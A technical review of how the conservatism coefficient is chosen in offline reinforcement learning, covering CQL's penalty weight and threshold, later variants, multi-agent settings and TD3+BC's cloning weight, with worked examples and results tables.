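# Tuning conservatism coefficients in offline reinforcement learning without online evaluation

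## Why offline reinforcement learning needs a conservatism setting, and why it is hard to choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make sequences of decisions. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts its behaviour and repeats. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a decision rule only from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. This approach suits fields where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. No hospital would let a half-trained program treat patients, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but hospitals do have records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients.

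Most offline methods have a conservatism coefficient, a number that sets how strongly the learned policy must keep to what the logged data supports. It may be a penalty weight, a threshold or a budget. If it is too strict, the policy does little more than copy the logged behavior, including its mistakes, and if it is too loose, the policy may fail badly the first time anyone uses it. Running the policy would help show which has happened, but an offline user usually can't do that, or can do it only a few times.

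### States, actions and the critic

The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the system is in a state s, such as the joint positions of a robot. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The system then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

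Many methods also learn a critic, written Q(s, a). It is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. True values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of a state and action equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state and action. Training turns this equation into an update. For each logged transition (s, a, r, s′) the algorithm computes a target and moves Q(s, a) towards it. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the target is

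r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The Bellman error is the gap between the critic's value and its target, the expected reward plus the discounted next value. Training the critic toward this target is called bootstrapping because the target includes the critic's own estimate of the next value. Actor-critic methods replace the explicit maximum over actions with a second network, the actor, which is trained to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. This has much the same effect as taking the maximum.

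The behaviour policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the log. Its support in a state is the set of actions it takes there with non-negligible probability. An action is out-of-distribution in a state if the log rarely or never contains it there.

### How overestimates enter training and stay there

The Q-learning target uses the reward and next state s′ from the log, but it takes the maximum of the critic's values over every possible next action a′. This includes actions that nobody ever took in s′, for which the critic's value is a neural network's extrapolation.

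In an invented example, every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. In state s′, the log contains only the action "slow", and the critic has correctly learned its true value of 10. The unlogged action "fast" has a true value of 2 in s′, but the critic happens to output 15.

1. The maximum selects "fast", so the target for the logged action that led to s′ is 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
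2. The critic fits the target. A state and action that the log covers well now carry a wrong value.
3. One step further back, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14.5 = 14.05, where it should again be 10.
4. The finished policy follows the highest value, takes "fast" in s′, and collects 2.

The critic can overestimate the maximum value even if its errors average zero for every action. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains this using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of the noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values. Taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values were overestimated. The overestimation is worse with small logs, according to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), because more actions are missing from them and networks extrapolate less reliably.

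In online training, such an error tends to be corrected. The policy tries "fast", the poor result enters the data, and the next updates lower the estimate of 15. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that the error can even be useful online, since it leads the agent to explore untried actions. In offline training, the policy cannot try "fast", so the log never gains the transition that would correct the estimate.

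This problem is generally called distribution shift, meaning that a model is trained on one distribution of inputs and then used on another. Levine and colleagues separate two forms of it. During training, only the actions shift, because the algorithm queries the critic at logged states but with the learned policy's actions. At deployment, the states shift too, because a policy that acts differently reaches states that the log does not cover.

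Fujimoto and colleagues found this problem surprisingly severe in practice. They trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three kinds of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first dataset held everything that another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps of deliberately noisy training. The second came from an agent that was still learning, and the offline agent, which could not act in the environment, trained on the same data at the same time. The third came from a trained expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert's data, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose extrapolated values were higher.

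Collecting more of the same data does not seem to solve the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running task in which the return of an offline-trained policy first improves and then collapses during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting.

Later work suggests that overestimated values are not the root cause of the failure. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the two-agent arrangement on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed, and the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. When the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets on four games, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed to learn in all but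 the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it, and that the root cause is how the network extrapolates to actions that are rare in the data. Consistent with this, the performance gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. Inflated critic values are therefore a bad sign when tuning, but a policy can still be poor without them.

### Three responses, each with its own coefficient

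One response is to lower the critic's value estimates for actions that the logged data doesn't support. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) adds a term with weight α to the critic's training loss, which pushes down the values of actions outside the data. Related methods estimate the critic's uncertainty and subtract α times that uncertainty from its value estimates.

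Another approach leaves the critic's loss unchanged and penalises the learned policy for differing from the behaviour policy. The algorithm multiplies a measure of this difference by α and subtracts the result from the reward or from the policy's objective. Some methods instead require the difference to stay below a budget ε.

The remaining response forbids actions outside the behaviour policy's support, however high the critic's value estimates for them. The method has to set a threshold for how improbable an action can be under the behaviour policy before it is forbidden. Within the support, the learned policy can concentrate on any action, even one that the behaviour policy took only occasionally.

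A larger penalty weight or a higher probability threshold makes a method more conservative, but a larger budget makes it less conservative.

No single value suits every dataset. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random. No action is then out-of-distribution, and standard methods can do very well without a constraint. A penalty on the distance from that behaviour policy would do harm, because it would force the learned policy to stay close to random. In Fujimoto's expert dataset, by contrast, the logged actions covered a narrow range, and learning without a constraint failed badly. The right degree of strictness therefore depends on how widely the behaviour policy spread its actions and on how good those actions were, since staying close to a poor policy gives a poor policy. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping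 Error Reduction* (2019) describes the same trade-off, in which staying within the data can mean settling for a suboptimal solution.

The conservatism coefficient is a hyperparameter, a number that the user fixes before training. Hyperparameters in general can affect results considerably. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) found that they caused more variation in results than the random seed that starts each run in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset examined.

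### Evaluating a policy and selecting one

In supervised learning, a user can choose such a setting quickly. The user holds out some labelled examples, trains one model for each candidate setting, and keeps the model with the lowest error on the held-out examples. This works because the held-out error estimates the quantity the user cares about.

The user cares about the return of a policy that has never run. Held-out transitions from the log record what followed the behaviour policy's actions, so the critic's Bellman error on them measures how consistent the critic is on those actions, not the new policy's return. The critic's own prediction of the return is no safer, because it is most inflated where the constraint is weakest. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted return therefore tends to give too weak a constraint.

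Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected, is easily confused with offline policy selection, which uses only logged data to choose among trained policies, and so among their hyperparameters. Selection seems easier because it requires only the correct ranking of the candidates. An evaluation that overestimates every return by exactly 30 points is inaccurate but still ranks the policies correctly.

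In the worst case, though, selecting a policy is no easier than evaluating one. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves this by using a selection method to estimate a policy's value. The proof constructs a slightly larger problem with two candidates, one that takes a known reward at the start and stops, and one that runs the policy. Repeatedly raising the reward when the method selects the policy, and lowering it when the method selects the reward, narrows down the policy's value to any desired precision. A method that could always select well from little data could therefore also evaluate well from little data. Earlier results rule that out, because without further assumptions, the number of logged episodes that evaluation needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

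This applies to the hardest problems, and many real ones are easier. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice will do. But it means that every selection method that works relies on some assumption, typically that the log covers the actions the candidates would take.

Most benchmark papers avoid the difficulty by training policies with several settings, running each policy in the simulator and reporting the best. Liu and colleagues call this practice contrary to the spirit of offline reinforcement learning. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) is unusual in acknowledging that tuning in the simulator may look like "cheating". It defends the practice by arguing that a robotics team could feasibly test a small number of trained policies on the real machine. That seems fair where the number really is small. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*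 (2021) treats the number of policies that a user can run as an explicit budget, and finds on a Hopper task that the preferred algorithm can change with that budget.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies hyperparameter selection as a key obstacle to deployment where simulators are unavailable and live experiments are costly. The researchers worked with a municipal water treatment plant. A coefficient tuned in a benchmark simulator gives the operator of such a plant little guidance.

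### Scoring a selection method

Benchmarks are still useful for testing selection methods because a method's choices can be checked afterwards. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained many policies, estimated the value of each from the logged data, and then ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its actual value. They scored the estimates mainly with two measures.

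Rank correlation (Spearman's, in their case) is the correlation between the candidates' ranks by estimated value and their ranks by actual value. It is 1 if the two orders agree, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Regret@k measures the loss from running only the k candidates with the highest estimates and keeping the best of them. It is the actual value of the best candidate overall minus the actual value of the best among those k.

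The following numbers are invented. A user has trained four policies that differ only in their conservatism coefficient.

| Setting | True value | Estimated value | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 50 | 52 | 3 | 4 |
| Fairly strict | 60 | 65 | 1 | 3 |
| Fairly loose | 55 | 75 | 2 | 2 |
| Loosest | 20 | 80 | 4 | 1 |

The estimates are nearly right for the strictest setting and drift upwards as the constraint loosens, as overestimation would produce. A user who trusts them deploys the loosest setting, which is the worst of the four, so regret@1 is 60 - 20 = 40. A user who can run two policies tries the two loosest settings and keeps the fairly loose one, so regret@2 is 60 - 55 = 5. The true and estimated ranks differ by 1, 2, 0 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 - 6 × 14 / (4 × (4² - 1)) = -0.4.

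Rank correlation can be high even when regret is also high. If the estimated ranking of a hundred candidate policies is correct except that the worst is placed first, the rank correlation is about 0.94, but a user with a single trial deploys the worst policy. Regret is the better measure for someone who will run only one policy or a handful.

The table simplifies real results but represents them fairly. On simulated humanoid tasks, Paine and colleagues found that a method that does not keep its policy close to the behaviour policy could rank best by its own critic's estimates but perform worst.

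Regret also has to be judged against the task's range of returns, since a loss of 40 may be trivial in one task and a complete failure in another. Papers therefore often convert returns to normalised scores, on which a random policy gets 0 and a reference policy gets 1 (or 100). D4RL, the most widely used set of offline benchmark datasets, supplies a fixed expert return for each environment as the reference. Omi and colleagues instead use the dataset's average return, so a score of 1 in their results means only that a policy does as well as the data it learned from.

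## The penalty weight in conservative Q-learning

In conservative Q-learning, the conservatism coefficient is a penalty weight, α, on one term of the critic's training loss. The term is simple enough that one can work out by hand how α changes the critic's values. Kumar and colleagues proved how large α has to be for the critic to stop overestimating a policy's value, but users can't take α straight from that proof. Experiments with later versions of the method suggest that setting α either too high or too low can hurt performance.

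### The objective

An ordinary critic learns by reducing its squared Bellman error on the logged transitions. Conservative Q-learning adds two averages of the critic's own values, so that training minimises

α · (mean of Q(s, a) over a from μ − mean of Q(s, a) over a from β) + ½ · mean of (Q(s, a) − target)²

over the states in the log. Here β is the behaviour policy, and μ is a comparison distribution over actions, which the algorithm chooses. The target is the same as in ordinary training.

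Minimising the first mean lowers the values of the actions that μ favours. The second mean is subtracted, so training raises the values of the logged actions. The two effects cancel for actions that μ and β choose equally often. The squared error limits both effects because it grows as values move away from their targets, and α sets how far the penalty can move them. Setting α to zero removes the penalty and leaves ordinary training.

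The choice of μ determines which actions the penalty affects. Kumar and colleagues choose a μ that gives more probability to actions with higher current Q-values. In the main version of the method, the first mean then becomes the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions, a smooth approximation of the maximum. In the earlier example, the penalty would concentrate on the overvalued action "fast" and keep lowering its value for as long as it stayed well above the others. The method also needs no separate model of the behaviour policy, since the logged actions are samples from it.

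### What the theorem guarantees

The central result, Theorem 3.2, concerns the critic's estimate of the value of a policy π when μ equals π. It assumes that the critic can represent any set of values exactly. With high probability, the estimate in each logged state is then no higher than the true value, minus a penalty proportional to α, plus an allowance for sampling error. The size of the penalty depends on

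D(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1).

This is zero if π matches the behaviour policy, and it grows as π puts probability on actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. If π always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes a tenth of the time, D(s) is 9. The penalty outweighs the sampling error in every logged state if

α > C · R / (1 − γ) × max over s of 1 / (√n(s) · D(s)).

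R is the largest possible size of a reward, and n(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the log. The constant C depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are and how much certainty the user wants.

By the formula, a larger log should need a smaller α, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues did use a smaller α with more data. They set it to 4 when training on 1% of everything an online agent had seen, 1 for 10%, and 0.5 for the first 20%. Between the first two settings, the data grew tenfold, which would justify dividing α by about 3.2, and they divided it by 4. This agreement is loose and hardly a test of the formula, because they don't give a procedure for choosing the values.

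As a recipe for computing α, the condition runs into several problems:

- Nobody knows C. The user would have to estimate the noise in the rewards and transitions, from the same log whose sampling error is the concern.
- The count n(s) means little for a robot, whose joint angles almost never repeat exactly. Nearly every state has a count of one.
- D(s) depends on π, and π is the outcome of training with α. The user would need to know the result before choosing the setting.
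- Where π matches the behaviour policy exactly, D(s) is zero and no finite α satisfies the condition, although copying the logged behaviour is the safest thing a policy can do.
- The factor R / (1 − γ) is the largest return that could ever occur. With γ at 0.99, it is a hundred times the largest reward, so the resulting α may be far larger than the task needs.

Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to linear critics and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks to future work.

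A more basic problem is that the condition only sets a minimum for α, and this would be true even if someone could compute every term. Any larger α also satisfies the condition, however extreme. A critic that assigns minus one million to every state and action gives a valid lower bound on most tasks, but it is useless for choosing an action. A valid lower bound means that the policy should do at least as well as the critic predicts, but it does not imply that the policy is better than one trained with a different α.

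An ablation in the same paper illustrates the difference. It removed the second mean, which pushes up the values of logged actions, leaving a looser but still valid lower bound. On Hopper data from a partly trained policy, the critic then underestimated the true value by 157 on average, compared with 7 for the full method, and the return fell by almost half, from 1866 to 1028. On Hopper data that also included an expert's runs, the underestimate grew from 43 to 151, but the return hardly changed (3628 with the second mean and 3610 without it).

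Kumar and colleagues also prove that conservative Q-learning in effect maximises the return in a model built from the log, minus α / (1 − γ) times the average of D(s) over the states that the policy visits in that model. From this, they derive a limit on how far the new policy's return can fall below the behaviour policy's. A larger α keeps D(s) small, which reduces the part of the limit that comes from sampling error, but also leaves the policy less room to improve. The limit contains the same kind of unknown constants and is relative only to the behaviour policy.

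### One state and two actions

A small example shows what α trades off. Suppose that there is only one state, and that the episode ends after one action. The target for each action is then just its average logged reward, r(a). If μ stays fixed, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α · (μ(a) / β(a) − 1).

The behaviour policy took a common action 90% of the time and a rare action 10% of the time. The average logged reward is 0.5 for the common action and 1.0 for the rare one. The distribution μ gives each action a probability of 0.5.

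- For the common action, 0.5 / 0.9 − 1 = −0.444, so Q = 0.5 + 0.444α.
- For the rare action, 0.5 / 0.1 − 1 = 4, so Q = 1.0 − 4α.

Without a penalty, the critic assigns a higher value to the rare action. The two values are equal when 4.444α = 0.5, or α = 0.1125, and above that the common action has the higher value. At α = 0.1, the values are 0.544 for the common action and 0.6 for the rare one, and at α = 0.2, they are 0.589 and 0.2. The penalty raises the common action's value above its logged average, which is why the theorem bounds the policy's average value and not the value of each action.

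Suppose that a log has 20 episodes, each with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The behaviour policy took the common action 18 times, with 9 successes, and the rare action twice, with 2 successes. Whether α should be above or below 0.1125 depends on the rare action's true success rate, which two trials can't settle. If the rare action always succeeds, an α above 0.1125 loses an average reward of 0.5 per episode. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, an α below 0.1125 loses an average of 0.2 per episode, yet the rare action would still succeed both times in 9% of such logs. No calculation on the log alone can determine which case is true. Outside knowledge of the task might help, as would a few more trials of the rare action.

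Meeting the theorem's condition does not guarantee that the critic prefers the common action. For the uniform policy, D(s) is 0.5 × (−0.444) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.78. With 20 visits, a largest reward of 1 and no future rewards, the condition becomes α > 0.126 · C. If C is 1, every α that meets the condition makes the critic prefer the common action. If C is 0.5, an α of 0.07 meets the condition, but the critic still prefers the rare action.

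The units of reward matter as well. If the same rewards are recorded in cents instead of dollars, the averages become 50 and 100, and the preferred action flips at α = 11.25. The decision is the same, but an α of 1, which was strict before, now makes almost no difference. Task length has a similar effect, because values are sums of rewards over many steps. An α from one paper therefore doesn't transfer to another task unless the critic's values are of similar size.

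### Replacing the weight with a threshold

Kumar and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts α during training, which they call CQL-Lagrange after the mathematical technique behind it. The user sets a threshold, τ, for the gap between the soft maximum of the critic's values and their mean over the logged actions. Training minimises over the critic, and maximises over α ≥ 0, the expression

α · (gap − τ) + ½ · mean of (Q(s, a) − target)².

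α rises while the gap is above τ, which strengthens the penalty, and falls towards zero once the gap is below τ. Lowering the threshold τ therefore makes training more conservative, as does raising α.

The algorithm finds α by itself, but the user still has to choose the threshold. In the one-state example with μ fixed, that choice determines which action the critic values more. The gap is 0.2 − 1.78α, so a threshold of 0.1 makes α settle at 0.056, where the rare action has the higher value, and a threshold of −0.1 makes it settle at 0.169, where the common action does. The threshold is in the same units as the critic's values, so a suitable choice still depends on the reward scale. Omi and colleagues later found the threshold to be the method's most influential setting in continuous control.

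Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 on D4RL. They settled on 10 for the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated robots such as Hopper learn to move, and on 5 for two groups of manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, Franka Kitchen and Adroit. They report that these choices needed no online evaluation, because they looked only at the critic's predicted values on logged states and actions:

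- With τ at 2, α sometimes grew into the millions, and the predicted values fell as low as minus a million, on every group of tasks.
- With τ at 10, the values on a number of the human-demonstration tasks diverged above a million. With τ at 5, they stayed below the true values.
- On the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, both 5 and 10 gave stable values.

The lowest threshold may make α run away because no critic can reach it. With a finite set of actions, the gap can never be smaller than the entropy of the behaviour policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For a behaviour policy that chooses uniformly among four actions, the entropy is about 1.39, so α keeps growing if the threshold is lower than that. The D4RL tasks have continuous actions, for which the exact limit is different, but an unreachable threshold would also make α keep growing there.

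This is a real case of choosing a conservatism coefficient from logged data, and later robot-learning work developed such checks on training curves much further. The check was coarse, though. The failures it caught were off by a factor of thousands or more, and it could not separate 5 from 10 on the Gym-MuJoCo tasks. The claim also covers only the threshold. The same appendix justifies the policy's learning rate by how well each value performed on particular tasks, which suggests that the researchers looked at returns when setting it.

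The paper claims that the adaptive version beats a fixed α, based on a comparison with a single fixed value, α = 5. The figures below are average returns. For AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, these amount to success rates.

| Dataset | Fixed α = 5 | Adaptive α, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1583.4 | 1866.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3589.4 | 3628.4 |
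| Walker2d, mixed | 1055.7 | 1227.2 |
| Walker2d, random-expert | 3934.5 | 4183.0 |
| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| AntMaze, large-diverse | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| AntMaze, large-play | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The paper also reports a large gain on mixed Hopper data, from 1002.8 to 1866.1. But 1866.1 is also the figure for the medium data, and another ablation in the paper gives 1563.2 for the mixed data, so 1866.1 may be a copying error. The adaptive version would still be ahead at 1563.2.

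On the walking and hopping tasks, the adaptive version scores 1% to 18% higher in the table, and the paper describes the two versions as generally comparable. The adaptive version has a clear advantage only on AntMaze. But an AntMaze run has a return of at most 1, while good Hopper runs have returns in the thousands, so a weight of 5 is a much heavier penalty relative to the rewards on AntMaze. A smaller fixed α might have narrowed the gap there. The comparison shows that one threshold carried over between tasks with very different rewards better than one weight did, but not that adapting α beats a fixed α chosen well for each task.

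### Too little penalty and too much

The most informative sweep of a penalty weight comes from a variant of conservative Q-learning. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) argue that the original method penalises too many actions. Neural networks interpolate well between data points, so the critic's values for actions close to the logged ones may be accurate enough without a penalty. Their variant trains a second network to reconstruct logged actions, and treats an action as out-of-distribution if its reconstruction error exceeds the average error on the log. It penalises only those actions, with a weight α. This α has the same role as the original weight, but the values of the two are not interchangeable because they multiply different penalties.

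Shimizu and colleagues list the weight that they used for each dataset. These are the values for the three walking and running robots:

| Source of the data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.1 | 1 | 15 |
| Partly trained policy (medium) | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Training history up to that policy (medium-replay) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Partly trained policy and expert (medium-expert) | 4 | 15 | 1.5 |
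| Expert | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The weights differ by a factor of 300 across the table, and by a factor of 100 for HalfCheetah alone, where only the source of the data changes. They follow no obvious rule. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, data that include an expert's runs went with larger weights, as one might expect, since a good policy takes a narrow range of actions. For Walker2d, the order is reversed, with a weight of 15 for random data and 1 for expert data. Some of this may be noise, since tuning can select almost any weight when many do equally well on a task. The researchers name the need for extensive tuning as a limitation of their method and suggest that a Lagrange version could remove that need, but they did not test one.

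They also varied the weight on three HalfCheetah datasets. The next table gives D4RL's normalised scores on the 100-point scale, with the standard deviation across training runs. The three middle columns show the scores for fixed weights, from smallest to largest.

| Dataset | No penalty | Lowest weight | Middle weight | Highest weight | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3 ± 19.2 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 51.1 ± 0.4 | 46.5 ± 0.3 | 68.3 ± 1.6 |
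| Medium-replay | 37.5 ± 12.3 | 50.7 ± 0.4 | 46.0 ± 0.7 | 43.7 ± 0.2 | 57.2 ± 1.8 |
| Medium-expert | 16.6 ± 6.7 | 92.2 ± 8.5 | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 96.8 ± 0.3 | 98.8 ± 0.6 |

Removing the penalty did the most damage on the medium-expert data, where the score fell from 98.8 to 16.6. It also made results erratic on the medium data, where the standard deviation without a penalty was 19.2 points, so repeated training runs could produce anything from a very poor policy to a decent one.

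On the medium and medium-replay data, the score fell steadily as the penalty weight rose, and at the highest weight it was 22 and 14 points below the tuned score. On the medium data, the highest weight averaged 46.5, slightly worse than the 48.3 with no penalty. However, the results at the highest weight were very consistent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. Someone who can deploy only one policy may well prefer a reliable 46.5, since a single policy trained without the penalty could score far below the 48.3 average. The researchers attribute the loss to mistakes by the network that separates familiar from unfamiliar actions, which cause the penalty to lower the estimated values of some well-supported actions too.

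On the medium-expert data, scores were nearly flat once there was some penalty, staying between 92.2 and 98.8 for all three fixed weights, so a user mainly had to avoid a weight of zero. The choice mattered more on the medium data, where a user had to find a small weight and could lose about a third of the score by picking the highest.

As expected, the critic's average values rose when the weight was small and fell when it was large. A user without a simulator could see this pattern but couldn't tell from it which weight scored 68.3.

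The same researchers also removed the penalty on AntMaze, where the effect was smaller. On one large maze, the score was 62.6 without the penalty and 60.0 with it. On another, it was 61.6 without and 67.2 with. The standard deviations ranged from about 10 to 33 points, so neither difference means much. On AntMaze, though, the method has a second conservatism coefficient, which weights a term that keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones, and the researchers left it unchanged. This second constraint is probably a large part of why removing the penalty had little effect, so it would be risky to conclude that AntMaze needs no conservatism.

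### One weight for several agents or several tasks

In *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) varied α on World, a simulated task in which several simple agents move around a plane. They found that α mattered more on narrow data, from an expert or a partly trained policy, than on wide data, from a random policy or a training history. This makes sense if wide data leave the critic few actions to extrapolate to, so that the penalty has little to correct. However, they show curves for only one task, and the HalfCheetah sweep only partly fits the result. In that sweep, the choice among positive weights mattered about as much on the wide medium-replay data as on the narrow medium data, and least on the medium-expert data.

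Shao and colleagues' main result is that penalising agents one at a time keeps the penalty from growing with the number of agents. The obvious way to apply conservative Q-learning to a team is to treat it as one agent whose action is the combination of everyone's actions. A combination can be rare in the log even if each of its parts is common. If D_i is the D(s) of agent i, and the agents act independently, the penalty on the whole team is the product of all the (D_i + 1), minus 1. With five agents that each have D_i = 1, this is 2⁵ − 1 = 31, so the same α penalises the team 31 times as heavily as one agent. Shao and colleagues' method penalises each agent's unusual actions while the others keep their logged actions, then takes a weighted average over the agents. In the example, that average is 1 for a team of any size.

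In small battles in the video game StarCraft II, three-agent teams trained on data from fully trained teams won 92% of the time with the joint penalty and 99% with the averaged penalty. With five agents on a harder map, the figures were 1% and 84%, and with six agents they were 0% and 70%. The maps differ in difficulty as well as team size, but on a separate task designed to vary only the number of agents, the joint penalty also performed much worse as the team grew.

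These failures are worse than an overly strict penalty would usually cause. A policy that copied the data won 82% of battles on the five-agent map, so a heavy penalty that only held the team to its logged behaviour should have done about as well. Shao and colleagues blame excessive pessimism and report that the critic's values became very low or even negative. The joint version also had to estimate its penalty from a sample of an enormous number of action combinations, which may have contributed. The comparison did not sweep α, and a much smaller weight might have improved the joint version's results somewhat. The safest reading is that a weight that worked for a small team may be far too strict for a larger one.

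A similar problem can arise when one critic has to serve many tasks. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained agents on logs without rewards and gave them a reward function only afterwards. As the logs became smaller and less varied, predicted values rose while actual returns stayed low, which is the overestimation that conservative Q-learning is meant to prevent. They added its penalty for a range of possible tasks at once, but found that fixed values of α led to "fragile performance" and switched to adjusting α at every training step. They don't explain the fragility, but reward scale is a plausible reason. Different reward functions produce values of different sizes, so a single fixed weight could be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

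## Constraints that keep a policy near the data or within its support

Reward scale causes fewer problems when the penalty acts on the policy instead of the critic, because the distance between the learned policy's actions and the logged ones doesn't depend on how large the rewards are. A support constraint should in principle be easier to set than a distance penalty, because it requires only a rough estimate of which actions the behaviour policy rarely takes.

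### One default for the distance penalty

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a single term to TD3, an existing actor-critic algorithm. They call the result TD3+BC, where BC stands for behaviour cloning, the training of a policy to imitate logged actions. The actor outputs one action π(s) for each state, and training maximises the mean of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

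over the logged states and actions. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared difference can't exceed 4, whereas the Q-values grow with the rewards. To keep the two terms in balance, Fujimoto and Gu set

λ = α / (mean of |Q(s, a)|).

In this method, α multiplies the value term, so a larger α makes the policy less conservative. Using α this way is equivalent to giving the cloning penalty a weight of 1/α, which is 0.4 at the default α of 2.5.

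Suppose the average absolute value is 200, so λ is 0.0125, and the critic's estimate for some new action is 10 points higher than for the logged one. Moving to the new action gains 0.125, so the actor moves if the squared distance between the two actions is less than 0.125. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises the difference to 1,000 and lowers λ to 0.000125, so the gain is still 0.125.

The division removes the effect of scaling rewards but not of adding a constant to them. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward with γ at 0.99 raises every value by 100. The best policy stays the same, but the average value in the example rises to 300 and the gain falls to 0.083, so the same α is now more conservative.

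Fujimoto and Gu used a coefficient of 2.5 on all 15 D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their normalised scores, each on a 100-point scale, totalled 979.3, against 595.3 for pure cloning and 974.6 for the best competing method, which was considerably more complicated. When they tried other values, scores were practically the same at 2 and 3 but began to fall on some datasets at 1 and 4. This is good evidence for 2.5 as a default on these three robots, though the test covered only a fourfold range.

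Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later tested penalty weights from 0.001 to the default of 0.4 on most tasks, and slightly lower weights on AntMaze. They chose the best weight for each of 36 D4RL datasets by running policies in the simulator, and the default was best on 13. Tuning raised the average score from 63.4 to 71.8 on the walking and running robots, from 18.5 to 27.9 on AntMaze, and from 52.3 to 53.5 on Adroit, where a robot hand manipulates objects. For HalfCheetah alone, the best weight ranged from 0.001 on random data to 0.4 on expert data.

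All of these changes loosened the constraint, because 0.4 was the largest weight in the search. On simulated tasks with two robot hands, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better performance with an α of 0.2 than with 2.5, which means a penalty weight of 5, more than twelve times the default. So the default carried over well between similar robots, but elsewhere it was sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. As *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) notes, even with normalised Q-values, the user must still find an α that limits overestimation and allows the policy to improve on the data.

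A distance penalty can also keep a policy from reaching the best action even when the critic is accurate. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on a one-step task with two-dimensional actions. The value of an action is minus its squared distance from the origin, so the best action is (0, 0). The dataset contains 10,000 actions scattered around (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1. Policies trained with TD3+BC ended up between the two points.

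With an exact critic, the average absolute Q-value of the logged actions is 10, so the default α gives a λ of 0.25. The objective is then highest at (2, 2) / (1 + λ), or (1.6, 1.6). The policy moves only a fifth of the way to the best action, and it would need an α of 90 to move nine tenths of the way. Using an α that large would be reckless with a real critic, which is usually wrong far from the data.

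Small differences in such sensitivity tests may be noise. Fujimoto and Gu found that the final policies of every offline method they examined, including their own, varied widely in performance between episodes and between points late in training. A user who deploys a single policy could easily lose more from an unlucky stopping point than from setting the coefficient to 2 instead of 3.

### Separate weights for the actor and the critic

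Tarasov and colleagues kept the cloning term in the actor's objective and added a similar one to the critic's target. In their method, ReBRAC, the target for a logged transition is

r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − w₂ · (a′ − â′)²),

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state and â′ is the action in the log. The actor's penalty has its own weight, w₁. The critic's penalty lowers the value of any state from which the policy would go on to depart from the data, so it discourages the policy from reaching such states at all.

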